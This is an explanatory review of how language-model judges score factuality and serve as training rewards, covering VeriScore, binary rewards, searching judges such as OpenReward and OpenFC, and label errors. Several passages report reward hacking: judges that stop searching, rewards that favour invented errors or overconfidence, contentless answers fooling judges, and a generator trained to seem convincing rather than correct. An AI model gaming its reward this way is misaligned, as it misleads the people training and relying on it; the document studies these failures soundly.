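Judges trained on RAGTruth compare an answer with a document that comes with the question. When someone asks a chatbot about Marie Curie without supplying a document, the judge has to find evidence elsewhere or rely on what it learned in training. It also has to check whether the answer is factually correct rather than whether it is faithful to a document.

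### Checking an answer claim by claim

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims that make sense on their own. "She died there in 1934" becomes "Marie Curie died in France in 1934".
2. The model drops anything that evidence can't settle, such as opinions.
3. A program searches for evidence about each remaining claim.
4. A model reads the search results and labels each claim as supported or unsupported.
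5. A program combines the labels into a score.

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how three tools contributed to this design. FActScore (2023) established the idea of splitting an answer into small facts and reporting the share that a reliable source supports. It relied on Wikipedia, and in its best-known test, models write biographies. SAFE (2024) searched the web instead, which covers far more topics. VeriScore (2024) added the second step, so answers no longer lose points for statements that nobody could check.

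Checking each claim separately is wasteful because searches for claims about the same person tend to return the same pages. Zheng and colleagues found that between 24% and 67% of the links existing tools retrieved for an answer were repeats.

#### A worked example

Suppose a model answers, "Marie Curie's life is an inspiration to us all. Born in Warsaw in 1867, she won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, discovered uranium and died in 1936." The first sentence is an opinion, so the judge drops it. The second contains six claims. A search supports the place and year of birth and the two prizes. It does not support the claims about uranium and the year of death, since Curie discovered polonium and radium and died in 1934.

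Precision is the share of claims that are supported, here 4 of 6. It takes no account of what the answer leaves out, and nobody can list every fact that a good answer might contain. VeriScore therefore uses a fixed claim budget $K$, the number of supported claims expected of an answer. With $S$ supported claims out of $T$, precision and recall are

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)$$

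and F1 is again their harmonic mean.

The table compares four answers to the question about Curie, with a budget of eight claims.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer above | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Only her place and year of birth | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| A longer answer | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| A very long answer | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

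In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate the budget as the median number of supported claims in all the models' answers to a given kind of question. An answer's score therefore depends partly on which other models are in the comparison.

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false either. The search may have missed the right page, or the fact may not be online.

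### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Researchers at Meta turned this procedure into a training reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a project first published in August 2025, give an answer in the right format the reward

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu W$$

An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, because a model can reach perfect precision by stating a single safe fact. The logarithm makes each further fact worth less than the last. The third term discourages a model from collecting points for true facts that have little to do with the question. For this term, a language model compares the answer with one from a reference model, and $W$ is 1 if the answer is better than the reference and 0 otherwise.

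In one version, $\lambda$ is 0.01 and $\mu$ is 0.1, so winning the comparison adds as much reward as ten percentage points of precision, while doubling the number of supported claims adds less than one point's worth. If neither answer about Curie won its comparison, the six-claim answer would earn 0.59 and the two-claim answer 0.68, even though the six-claim answer has the higher F1. If only the six-claim answer won, it would move slightly ahead, at 0.69.

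GRPO needs a score for every rollout, and the original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran the claim extraction, searches and verification in parallel, which cut the time to less than five seconds. The models that extract and verify claims ran on 32 GPUs, as many as the training itself used.

#### Published results

The generator, Llama-3.1-8B, first learned to reason by imitating its own most precise answers, then trained with Dr. GRPO, the variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

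| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version without the detail term produced the paper's headline results of a 23-point gain in precision, 23% more supported claims and a win rate of 54.4%. With all three terms and the smaller weight on detail, the model states more facts but is slightly less precise and wins less often. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues consider both versions reasonable.

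The detail term was meant to stop answers from becoming less detailed, but this didn't happen even when only precision was rewarded. The 1 in the denominator may have helped a little, because it penalizes very short answers. Two correct claims out of two score 0.67, while thirty out of thirty score 0.97. The relevance term was necessary, since both versions without it had win rates well below 50%.

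The researchers also trained the model with direct preference optimization, using pairs of its own answers that differed in precision. This produced almost the same precision (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%. They credit their main method's better result to its reward and to online training, in which the model learns from new answers it generates during training. The reward probably accounts for most of the difference, because online training for precision alone reached a win rate of only 43.5%.

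VeriScore served as both the training reward and the final test. The test used different models from those used in training to extract and verify claims, which makes it less likely that the generator merely learned one verifier's quirks. But no people checked the answers, which would have cost an estimated $4 per answer, so mistakes common to both versions of VeriScore could inflate the gains.

### All or nothing

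Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a much coarser reward. A judge reads the whole answer alongside passages from web pages, and the reward is 0 if it finds any contradictions and 1 if it finds none. Scoring is two to four times as fast as with VeriScore because the judge doesn't split the answer into claims and the researchers collected the web pages before training.

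Under this reward, the six-claim answer about Curie gets 0 and the two-claim answer gets 1. An answer with one wrong date gets the same 0 as an answer with twenty. Unlike VeriScore, the judge accepts claims that it can't confirm. If the answer included the claim that Curie owned a gray cat, VeriScore would count it as unsupported unless a page mentioned the cat, but the binary reward would stay at 1 unless a page contradicted the claim.

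The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval measures the general quality of chat answers, with a language model as the grader.

| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

In long answers, the model mostly learned to leave out incorrect claims. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). The reward encourages shorter answers because an answer passes only if every claim in it does. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of passing, an answer with 30 claims would pass 4% of the time and one with 13 claims would pass 25%.

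The model also learned to say "I don't know", which contradicts nothing and so earns full reward. It did this on 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 22% to 40%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, it did as well as before training, which suggests it hadn't lost knowledge.

The reward does not stop a model from saying almost nothing. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model prevents this, and when Chen, Asai and colleagues made that penalty too weak, the answers became short and uninformative.

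#### Comparing the two rewards

The drop in AlpacaEval from 54.7 to 42.2 with a claim-by-claim reward doesn't show that the binary reward is better than Meta's full reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their VeriScore baseline as using precision, the share of correct claims, without a term for relevance. Meta's results show that rewarding precision alone lowers the win rate.

Luo and colleagues ran a fairer test by training five Qwen3 and Llama models with each reward, keeping the detail and relevance terms in Meta's. They measured F1 at a fixed claim budget on five sets of questions. For every model, the two rewards' average scores differed by at most 0.7 points, and the binary reward was ahead for three of the five. For Llama-3.1-8B, F1 rose from 61.5 to 68.0 with Meta's reward and 68.1 with the binary one. Qwen3-8B stayed at about 65.5 with both, whereas the original papers reported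 substantial gains.

Counting claims therefore had no clear advantage over a single yes-or-no verdict as a reward for the generator. The verdict is also cheaper.

Claim labels can still be useful for building fine-tuning data. Luo and colleagues used VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, had GPT-5 rewrite the final answer to rely only on the reliable steps, and fine-tuned the model on the results. This raised F1 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and 69.1 for Qwen3-8B, higher than with either reward. GPT-5 also graded the answers and may have favored those in its own style.

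### Scoring without a search

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (KLCF), Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) prepare the evidence before training to avoid searching during it. They want the model to state as much as possible of what it already knows, and nothing else.

For each training question, the team at Baidu sampled eight answers from the original model, extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia. They removed duplicates and trivia from the supported claims and used the rest as a checklist for that question. They also used the supported and refuted claims to train a truthfulness model, which estimates whether a single claim is true.

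During reinforcement learning, a model compares each new answer with the checklist. If the answer agrees with six of ten facts, contradicts two and omits two, checklist recall is 6 out of 10 and checklist precision is 6 out of 8. The truthfulness model covers the rest of the answer by scoring every claim from 0 to 1. Suppose these scores average 0.7. With the preferred weights of 0.25 for recall, 0.25 for precision and 0.5 for truthfulness, the factual part of the reward is 0.69. Smaller terms reward general quality and the right format and penalize excessive length.

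The table shows why the method needs both parts. The generator is Qwen2.5-14B, and all figures are percentages. Recall is for LongWiki, with a budget of 32 claims, and the win rate is against the original model on LongFact. LongWiki and LongFact are sets of questions that call for long answers.

| Reward | FActScore | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.8 | 66.1 | – |
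| FActScore | 54.8 | 53.2 | 54.7 |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 67.8 | 95.0 |
| Truthfulness model only | 69.6 | 36.9 | 36.8 |
| Both (KLCF) | 61.2 | 68.1 | 94.6 |

When trained with the truthfulness model alone, the generator became accurate but left out much of what it could have included. Training with the checklist alone kept its answers informative but barely improved their accuracy. Using both raised FActScore by 14 points without lowering recall. The very high win rates are less impressive than they look, because the original model had no chat training and the reward included a term for general quality.

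KLCF took 2.0 seconds to score an answer, while VeriScore took 10.9 seconds on the same test, even with its steps running in parallel. Preparing the checklists and training the truthfulness model took another 20 hours, but developers can reuse both. The method searches Wikipedia before the reinforcement learning stage, so Li and colleagues' description of the reward as free of retrieval applies only to that stage.

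#### What a judge can't know from memory

A truthfulness model cannot look anything up. If a restaurant changes its closing time after the model is trained, the model will keep marking the old time as correct. For obscure facts, such as the birthplace of a minor official, it can judge little more than whether the claim sounds plausible. TRM has the same weakness when it uses memorized knowledge to override a document.

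The judge may also make the same mistakes as the generator. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the original model's knowledge can be wrong and that their reward could reinforce the errors. Training the truthfulness model on labels from Wikipedia corrects some of these errors. The checklist contains only facts that the original model stated in one of its eight answers, so an answer gets no checklist credit for any other true fact.

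Zheng and colleagues measured how often judges accept unsupported claims, with and without a search. People labeled the claims in FaStFact-Bench, the second of their two datasets.

| Judge | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted: VeriFastScore data | Unsupported claims accepted: FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, from memory | 0 | 89% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, from memory | 0 | 69% | 42% |
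| FActScore | 36 | 57% | 47% |
| SAFE | 107 | 64% | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 55% | 50% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3 | 42% | 36% |

A small model that judges from memory accepts almost every claim, but a larger model has learned more facts. On FaStFact-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted fewer unsupported claims without searching than FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore did with dozens of searches. A search engine is evidently not enough if the judge searches for the wrong things or misreads the results. The comparison is approximate because the methods split answers into claims differently and the test counts only claims that match those in the dataset.

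### Judges that learn to search

EAVer, the judge in the table's last row, decides when to search. It groups claims about the same person or thing, searches only for groups where its verdict is uncertain, and writes a short summary of the evidence to reuse for later claims. Zheng and colleagues trained it on 1,447 examples written by Claude Opus 4.8, then on pairs containing a wrong verdict and its corrected version. They didn't use online reinforcement learning, but other researchers have used it to train judges that search while checking claims.

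#### OpenReward

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, trained a pairwise judge with GRPO. It reads a question and two long answers, and can search Wikipedia, scientific papers on arXiv or medical papers on PubMed. After each search it decides whether to search again or name the better answer. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\, R_{\text{tool}} & \text{if the verdict is right} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \end{cases}$$

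where $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if the judge chose the right search tool for the question and 0 otherwise. When the researchers rewarded only the verdict, the judge became lazy and stopped searching. When they rewarded the choice of tool even after a wrong verdict, it searched far too much. Making the bonus depend on a right verdict avoided both problems.

The 27,000 training pairs are synthetic. For each pair, a language model wrote a question about a document and answered it twice, once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document counts as the better one. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 new pairs made the same way.

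| Judge | Search | Wikipedia | Scientific | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 75.0% | 46.0% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 77.0% | 48.0% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 75.6% | 56.1% | 58.0% |
| RM-R1 (7B), trained further on the same pairs | No | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% |
| OpenReward (7B) | Yes | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |

OpenReward averages 91.3%, compared with 68.0% for the RM-R1 judge that trained on the same pairs but couldn't search. This gap is the best evidence that searching helped, although the two judges also started from different models.

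The results are weaker evidence of how well judges check facts. On medical questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 was right only a third of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. It must have consistently preferred the answers written without the document, perhaps because they were fuller or better organized. Some of those answers may have been just as accurate. A judge that trains on these pairs can learn which kind of answer is usually labeled as better. A judge that searches may also find the original document and pick the answer that resembles it, without identifying a false claim in the other.

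OpenReward's advantage is much smaller on unfamiliar data. It averaged 78.5% on two general benchmarks, PandaLM and RewardBench, compared with 78.1% for RRM, a reasoning judge that doesn't search. In a small evaluation of 150 cases, however, three volunteers rated the factuality of OpenReward's choices at 2.83 out of 3 and that of RM-R1's at 1.73.

#### OpenFC

OpenReward can only compare two answers. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that checks one claim at a time and gives one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough information. The last verdict lets it report that a search was inconclusive, which a judge with only two labels can't do. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) describes another claim checker trained with GRPO, which writes questions about the claim, then searches a fixed collection of evidence for the answers.

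OpenFC starts from Qwen3-8B and can search the web or open a page, up to 30 times per claim. It first learned from 4,361 examples in which GPT-5.1 had corrected another model's steps while that model worked. GRPO training then used claims that the judge had got wrong at least once in three attempts.

The judge gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0.05 for a valid format, plus a bonus of up to 0.15 for searching efficiently. It gets no bonus if it makes three or fewer tool calls, so it can't gain by giving up early. With more than three, the bonus halves for every two calls beyond the number used in the shortest successful attempt in the group. If that attempt used five calls, an attempt with nine would get a quarter of the bonus. The training also ignores tool calls that failed because a website was down, so that the judge doesn't learn to avoid sensible searches.

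During tests, the judge couldn't open professional fact-checking sites or pages published after the claim, so it couldn't just copy a published verdict. It averaged 70.4% accuracy over six benchmarks, the highest of the methods that Wang, Qiu and colleagues compared.

Using such a judge as a training reward would require many tool calls. An answer with 30 claims could need up to 900, and a GRPO group of eight such answers up to 7,200.

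## Errors that model graders make on fixed answers

Researchers usually test a judge on a fixed set of labeled answers before using it to train a generator, and these tests have exposed several kinds of error. Reinforcement learning clearly reduces false alarms, at least if the human labels are right. J1's consistency reward also made verdicts depend less on the order of the answers. The evidence that reinforcement learning reduces the other errors is weaker.

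### False alarms

Large general-purpose models find almost every hallucination that people marked in RAGTruth, but they also flag many answers in which people found none. In the HARPO project, Yu and colleagues tested judges of different sizes on the same 2,700 answers.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 69.3 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.5 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.5 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 50.0 | 97.6 |
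| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o | 55.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 54.8 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-4B trained with the span reward (HA-GRM) | 85.9 | 71.6 |

Larger untrained Qwen models catch more hallucinations but also raise more false alarms. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores imply that it flagged about 77% of the answers, while people had marked a hallucination in only 35%. On business descriptions, it flagged about 98% of the answers, including 94% of the clean ones. Its near-perfect recall there is little evidence that it can check facts, because flagging every answer would give perfect recall.

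GPT-5 showed the same pattern when it marked exact words in Dong and colleagues' tests.

The false alarms more likely come from the number of claims in each answer than from strictness about unmentioned details, since Niu and colleagues had their annotators mark such details even when they might be true. A judge flags an answer if it rejects even one claim. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag 40% of clean answers that make ten claims each.

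### Are the labels wrong instead?

The annotators may also have missed real errors, so some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. Two re-annotations of RAGTruth suggest they often did. One of them, RAGTruth++, raised the number of marked passages in its 408 answers from 86 to 865.

In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-annotated nearly the whole test set. A language model's judgments differed from the original labels on 1,546 of 2,675 answers, and two of the researchers reviewed each of these. They found at least one hallucination in 676 answers that previously had none marked, and the number of hallucinated answers rose to 1.68 times the original count.

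Many of the new errors are small. One source reports that an illness affected 100 people (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the answer gives "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another source names a plaintiff as Joe Doe, and the answer calls him John Doe.

Some of DeepSeek-V3.2's roughly 1,140 false alarms may have been real errors that the original labels missed. If all 676 newly found answers were among them, about 460 false alarms would remain, and the model's precision would rise from 45% to about 78%. Missing labels could therefore explain up to about 60% of its false alarms.

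Over-flagging also appeared in tests on the new labels. Yu, Zhang and colleagues built a checker that splits an answer into claims and compares each with the source. With the open model GLM-4.7 as the judge, the checker had 99.2% recall but only 66.3% precision. Flagging every answer would have given about 59% precision. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, precision was 78.1% and recall 92.0%, so the stronger model again flagged more.

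*LEMON* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B to mark hallucinations in new answers to RAGTruth's questions. Researchers then manually audited 90 of the answers, which contained 220 marked passages, and found that a clear majority of the marks were right. Most of the judge's mistakes were false alarms, and it rarely missed a clear hallucination.

#### Corrections in the other direction

The re-annotation covered only cases where a model had already disputed the label, which may have biased the reviewers toward the model's view. They separately checked 70 undisputed cases and found the labels over 98% accurate, but they could still have been too strict on the disputed ones.

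*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed other datasets and found more errors of the opposite kind, with more labels corrected from "unsupported" to "supported" than the other way. It covered 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking datasets, including the eleven in LLM-AggreFact. Two people examined each of 344 cases in which a model disagreed with the human label and three model graders approved the model's reasoning. The label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous. The 100 statements from RAGTruth went from 50 supported and 50 unsupported to 50 supported, 43 unsupported and seven ambiguous.

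The two reviews may be compatible, because Seo and colleagues checked single statements, after removing those that seemed impossible to verify, whereas Yu, Zhang and colleagues checked whole answers. If annotators overlook an error in only 5% of claims, about 40% of the ten-claim answers they mark as error-free will contain one, which is close to what the RAGTruth review found. A sample of 50 supported statements could easily miss errors that rare.

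Some cases have no clear answer. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a statement mentions the Red Devils and the document mentions only United. A reader who knows that both names refer to Manchester United may call the statement supported, and another reader may not. Even trained annotators make many mistakes on this kind of task. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that after two rounds of training, individual annotators were about 77% accurate. When two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

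Label errors at this rate can change how judges rank. In Seo and colleagues' comparison of nine models, the specialized judge MiniCheck originally ranked second, just ahead of OpenAI's o1. After they fixed the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases, o1 ranked second and MiniCheck fifth. However, the procedure somewhat favors large models, because they reviewed a label only if a large model had disputed it. Wrong labels that the large models agreed with stayed in the data.

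### What training does to false alarms

Reinforcement learning reduces over-flagging, as measured against the original labels. HA-GRM's training raised precision but lowered recall somewhat. Supervised fine-tuning did the same, so reinforcement learning isn't the only way to reduce over-flagging. Adding worked examples to the prompt can help a judge that hasn't been trained for the task. With nine examples, o1's macro-F1 on Seo and colleagues' corrected data rose from 85.4 to 88.7.

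But if the labels are incomplete, training on them also teaches a judge to ignore real errors. This effect may be large in LettuceDetect, the small tagger trained on RAGTruth's original labels. On the new labels, its precision is 90.7%, so many of its apparent false alarms were correct. Its recall is only 54.5%, compared with 78.1% for the larger version on the original labels. These figures imply that the small tagger caught only about a fifth of the hallucinated answers that the first annotators had missed. HA-GRM learned from the same kind of labels, so some of its higher precision may also come from learning to ignore real errors.

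#### A reward that increased false alarms

Reinforcement learning can also make a judge wrongly flag more supported claims. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter judge to check a claim against a document. The judge matches parts of the claim to parts of the source, reasons in steps, and gives a label with a confidence level. If the claim is unsupported, it also names the type of error and suggests a fix. GRPO training raised its macro-F1 on Seo and colleagues' corrected data from 64.9 to 69.0. The judge missed fewer unsupported claims after this training, but it wrongly flagged 35.9% of supported claims, up from 31.8%.

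Yuan and colleagues trace this to the part of the reward for describing errors. On an unsupported claim, the judge gets 1 for naming an error type and suggesting a fix, and 0 for leaving both out. On a supported claim, it gets 1 for leaving both out but still gets 0.3 for inventing an error. For this part alone, reporting an error has the higher expected reward unless the claim has at least a 59% chance of being supported.

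GRPO's normalization weakens this incentive, so the explanation may be incomplete. Still, the result contrasts with that of the span-F1 reward, which led judges to return empty lists more often. A fine-grained reward can push a judge in either direction, depending on how it scores an uncertain guess.

Reinforcement learning hurt the judge's performance most on HaluEval, a set of model-written hallucinations. On a balanced sample, its macro-F1 fell from 42.0 to 39.4. Flagging every claim would have scored 33.3.

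### Credit for answers without content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges comparing an answer with a reference solution accepted some answers with no content up to 80% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on similar answers labeled as wrong brought the rate close to zero, and the retrained judges still agreed closely with human graders.

The effect of reinforcement learning on these errors is less clear. The rubric judge that Yu, Wang and colleagues trained this way still sometimes gave credit to answers that never reached a conclusion, but that alone doesn't show whether the training helped.

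### Length, style and tone

Judges often favor longer answers, as Zarei and colleagues found when they didn't control the length of summaries. This preference isn't always a bias, since a longer answer may be better. But length is a particular problem when judging factuality, because each extra sentence could add an error.

Rewards designed for factuality can have similar faults. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) collected answers from generators trained with several methods and scored them all with each method's reward, adjusting for length. The rewards' scores conflicted with one another and with the factuality benchmarks. FLAME's reward scored the original model's answers above those of FLAME's own generator. The rewards from two other methods, KnowRL and FAITH, scored FLAME's answers above the original model's, which none of the benchmarks did. The paper concludes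 that such rewards give credit for length, format or brevity.

In KnowRL's case, part of the cause was that its factuality check looked up Wikipedia pages by title. Open-ended questions don't come with a title, so the factuality term contributed nothing on them.

RM-Bench tests more directly whether a judge can ignore style. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), it combines planted errors with differences in how polished the answers are. In the RightDiff experiments, reinforcement learning that rewarded only the judge's verdicts lowered its RM-Bench score, while rewarding both verdicts and reasons raised it. More than half of RM-Bench's questions are in math and code, and the rest cover chat and safety, so the result may not apply to checking a summary against its source.

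#### Tentative sources and confident answers

Fact-checkers need to consider tone because an answer can sound more certain than its source. One RAGTruth article discusses whether a fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone* for defamation and says the fraternity would have to establish damages, but the answer states that it "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm".

The original annotators missed many inferences presented as facts. These account for 621 (17.5%) of the 3,540 passages that Yu, Zhang and colleagues added. Their checker also misses such errors because it tends to treat a hedged statement and a firm one as equivalent when both cover the same topic. Reinforcement learning on the original labels is unlikely to fix this, because a judge would earn a lower reward for correctly marking a passage the annotators overlooked.

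#### The judge's own style

A judge may also rate text higher when it resembles the judge's own writing, and GPT-5 may have done this when it graded answers for Luo and colleagues. A good test would compare the judge's ratings of answers that make the same claims in different models' wording.

The main experiments on training judges with span rewards can't detect a judge's preference for its own style, because HARPO and SOPO trained Qwen models and no Qwen model wrote any of RAGTruth's answers. J1's consistency reward wouldn't remove this preference, because a judge can favor its own style whichever answer comes first.

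### Missing knowledge

The factuality part of *RewardBench 2* tests how well judges assess facts without a source document. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected 475 questions that people had asked chatbots and paired each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. They produced some of the answers by telling models to make subtle factual errors. The judge has to pick the accurate answer, so guessing would score 25%.

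The table combines results from Malik and colleagues with newer ones from *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The newer tests used only 375 of the questions, so small differences between the two years mean little.

| Judge | Year of test | Factuality accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, 72B | 2025 | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (scalar) | 2025 | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 82.7% |
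| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with written guidance | 2026 | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, with written guidance | 2026 | 64.3% |
| RRM, 32B | 2026 | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2026 | 52.2% |
| RM-R1, 7B | 2026 | 39.8% |

Differences in the models' knowledge don't fully explain the scores. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by nine points, although it is unlikely to know more facts. It may have learned to recognize the style of answers written to be wrong, or its training data may have resembled the test.

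Yue and colleagues had a language model study 100 labeled cases, write several versions of instructions for judging factuality, and keep the version that worked best on those cases. Adding these instructions to the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy by 15 points. General instructions can't supply the facts behind hundreds of unrelated questions, so many of the judge's errors must have come from how it compared the answers. The instructions may also have taught it the benchmark's conventions.

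DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell to 65.0% when it wrote new criteria for each question. Yue and colleagues examined the failures of a smaller judge that also wrote its own criteria. The most common problems were missing criteria and criteria that were too rigid or didn't fit, largely because the judge wrote them without seeing the answers.

RM-R1's low score shows that reinforcement learning on verdicts doesn't guarantee a good judge of facts. The comparison leaves out the model that RM-R1 started from, so it doesn't show whether the training did harm. The benchmark's labels are also uncertain. Two language models labeled the answers independently, and Malik and colleagues kept only the labels on which the models agreed. People spot-checked those labels, but a mistake that both models made could have remained.

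Reinforcement learning seems to help more when it teaches a judge to look facts up, as it did with OpenReward.

#### Connecting facts in a document

A supplied document doesn't help a judge that can't combine the facts in it. CoverBench and Hover are two sets of claims that require several steps of reasoning. On CoverBench, MiniCheck's macro-F1 was 59.3, compared with 75.1 for o1 with examples. On Hover, the scores were 74.9 and 85.3. Seo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge with and without 25,200 synthetic claims that each drew on several documents. The added data raised its score from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench and from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover. They used supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

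#### Answering from memory instead of checking

A judge can also work out its own answer and accept any claim that matches it, without comparing the claim with the document. TRM's training addresses the opposite error, trusting the document too much. Yuan and colleagues think that relying on its own answers explains why GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of only 48.6 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Their judge scored 72.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 82.7 after reinforcement learning.

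Yuan and colleagues credit the gain to the requirement that the judge cite the source at each reasoning step. But the citation reward only requires the judge to write at least five characters of evidence, so an invented quotation would pass. They also say the judge's tendency to flag too much helps it on this test. The gain is real, but it isn't good evidence that reinforcement learning taught the judge to read the document.

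### Confidence

Verdicts that a judge gives with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time. Developers could then send doubtful cases to a person or give them less weight in training. The probabilities a judge assigns to its verdicts are a poor guide to their accuracy because they tend to bunch near 0 and 1, so some developers prompt the judge to include a confidence level in its answer.

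Yuan and colleagues reward their judge for its stated confidence $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1. A right label adds $0.15\gamma$ to the reward and a wrong one subtracts $0.10\gamma$. If the judge's chance of being right is $q$, this part of the reward is on average

$$0.15\gamma q - 0.10\gamma(1-q) = \gamma\,(0.25q - 0.10)$$

The average grows with $\gamma$ whenever $q$ is above 0.4. With two possible labels, the judge can choose the likelier one and be right at least half the time, so it should always state full confidence. If it has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns 0.053 on average and stating 1 earns 0.075. The term therefore rewards overconfidence, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as rewarding calibrated confidence.

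A penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) would fix this. In the same example, the average penalty would be 0.30 for stating 1 and 0.21 for stating 0.7, which is the lowest possible.

Reinforcement learning can make calibration worse even without such a term. Yu and colleagues cite Damani and colleagues, who found that conventional training can worsen language models' calibration on unfamiliar benchmarks and proposed rewarding correctness and calibration together. HARPO's and SOPO's judges don't output a confidence score when they check an answer, so their results can't show whether training with span rewards also worsens judges' calibration.

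One part of RewardBench 2 tests a related skill with questions that have several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A judge does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the differences among the right answers. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 on this part, and the best judge scored 90.6. The test measures whether differences in score are meaningful, which matters when training a generator on those scores, but it doesn't measure whether a judge can detect its own possible errors.

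Comparing two judges' verdicts may be a better way to find doubtful cases than asking one judge how sure it is. In Seo and colleagues' tests, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 85.3% of the clear cases and 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. The difference may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers found the ambiguous cases by looking for disagreement between a model and the human label.

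## What happens when a generator is trained on the judge's verdicts

A judge that makes few mistakes on a fixed test can still be a poor training reward. The test answers don't depend on the judge, but during training the generator learns to produce more of whatever the judge scores highly, including false answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

The judge's random mistakes mostly cancel out, because a false claim that slips through once will usually lose reward the next time, but its consistent mistakes add up. Suppose all eight answers in a GRPO group contain a hallucination, and the judge misses only the one that presents a guess as a fact. If a clean verdict earns 1 and any other earns 0, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. Each time this happens, the generator becomes more likely to present guesses as facts.

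*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the effect on school math problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low, and then judged its own answers without a reference solution. Training favored the answers that the model accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

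The gap between the two depends on the generator's accuracy $a$, the share $f$ of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the share $m$ of right answers that it rejects:

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,m$$

Before training, the judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers, so the gap was already 51 points. Training made the wrong answers more convincing and widened the gap to 74 points. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the known solutions, the gap hardly changed, so the judge's reward caused the widening.

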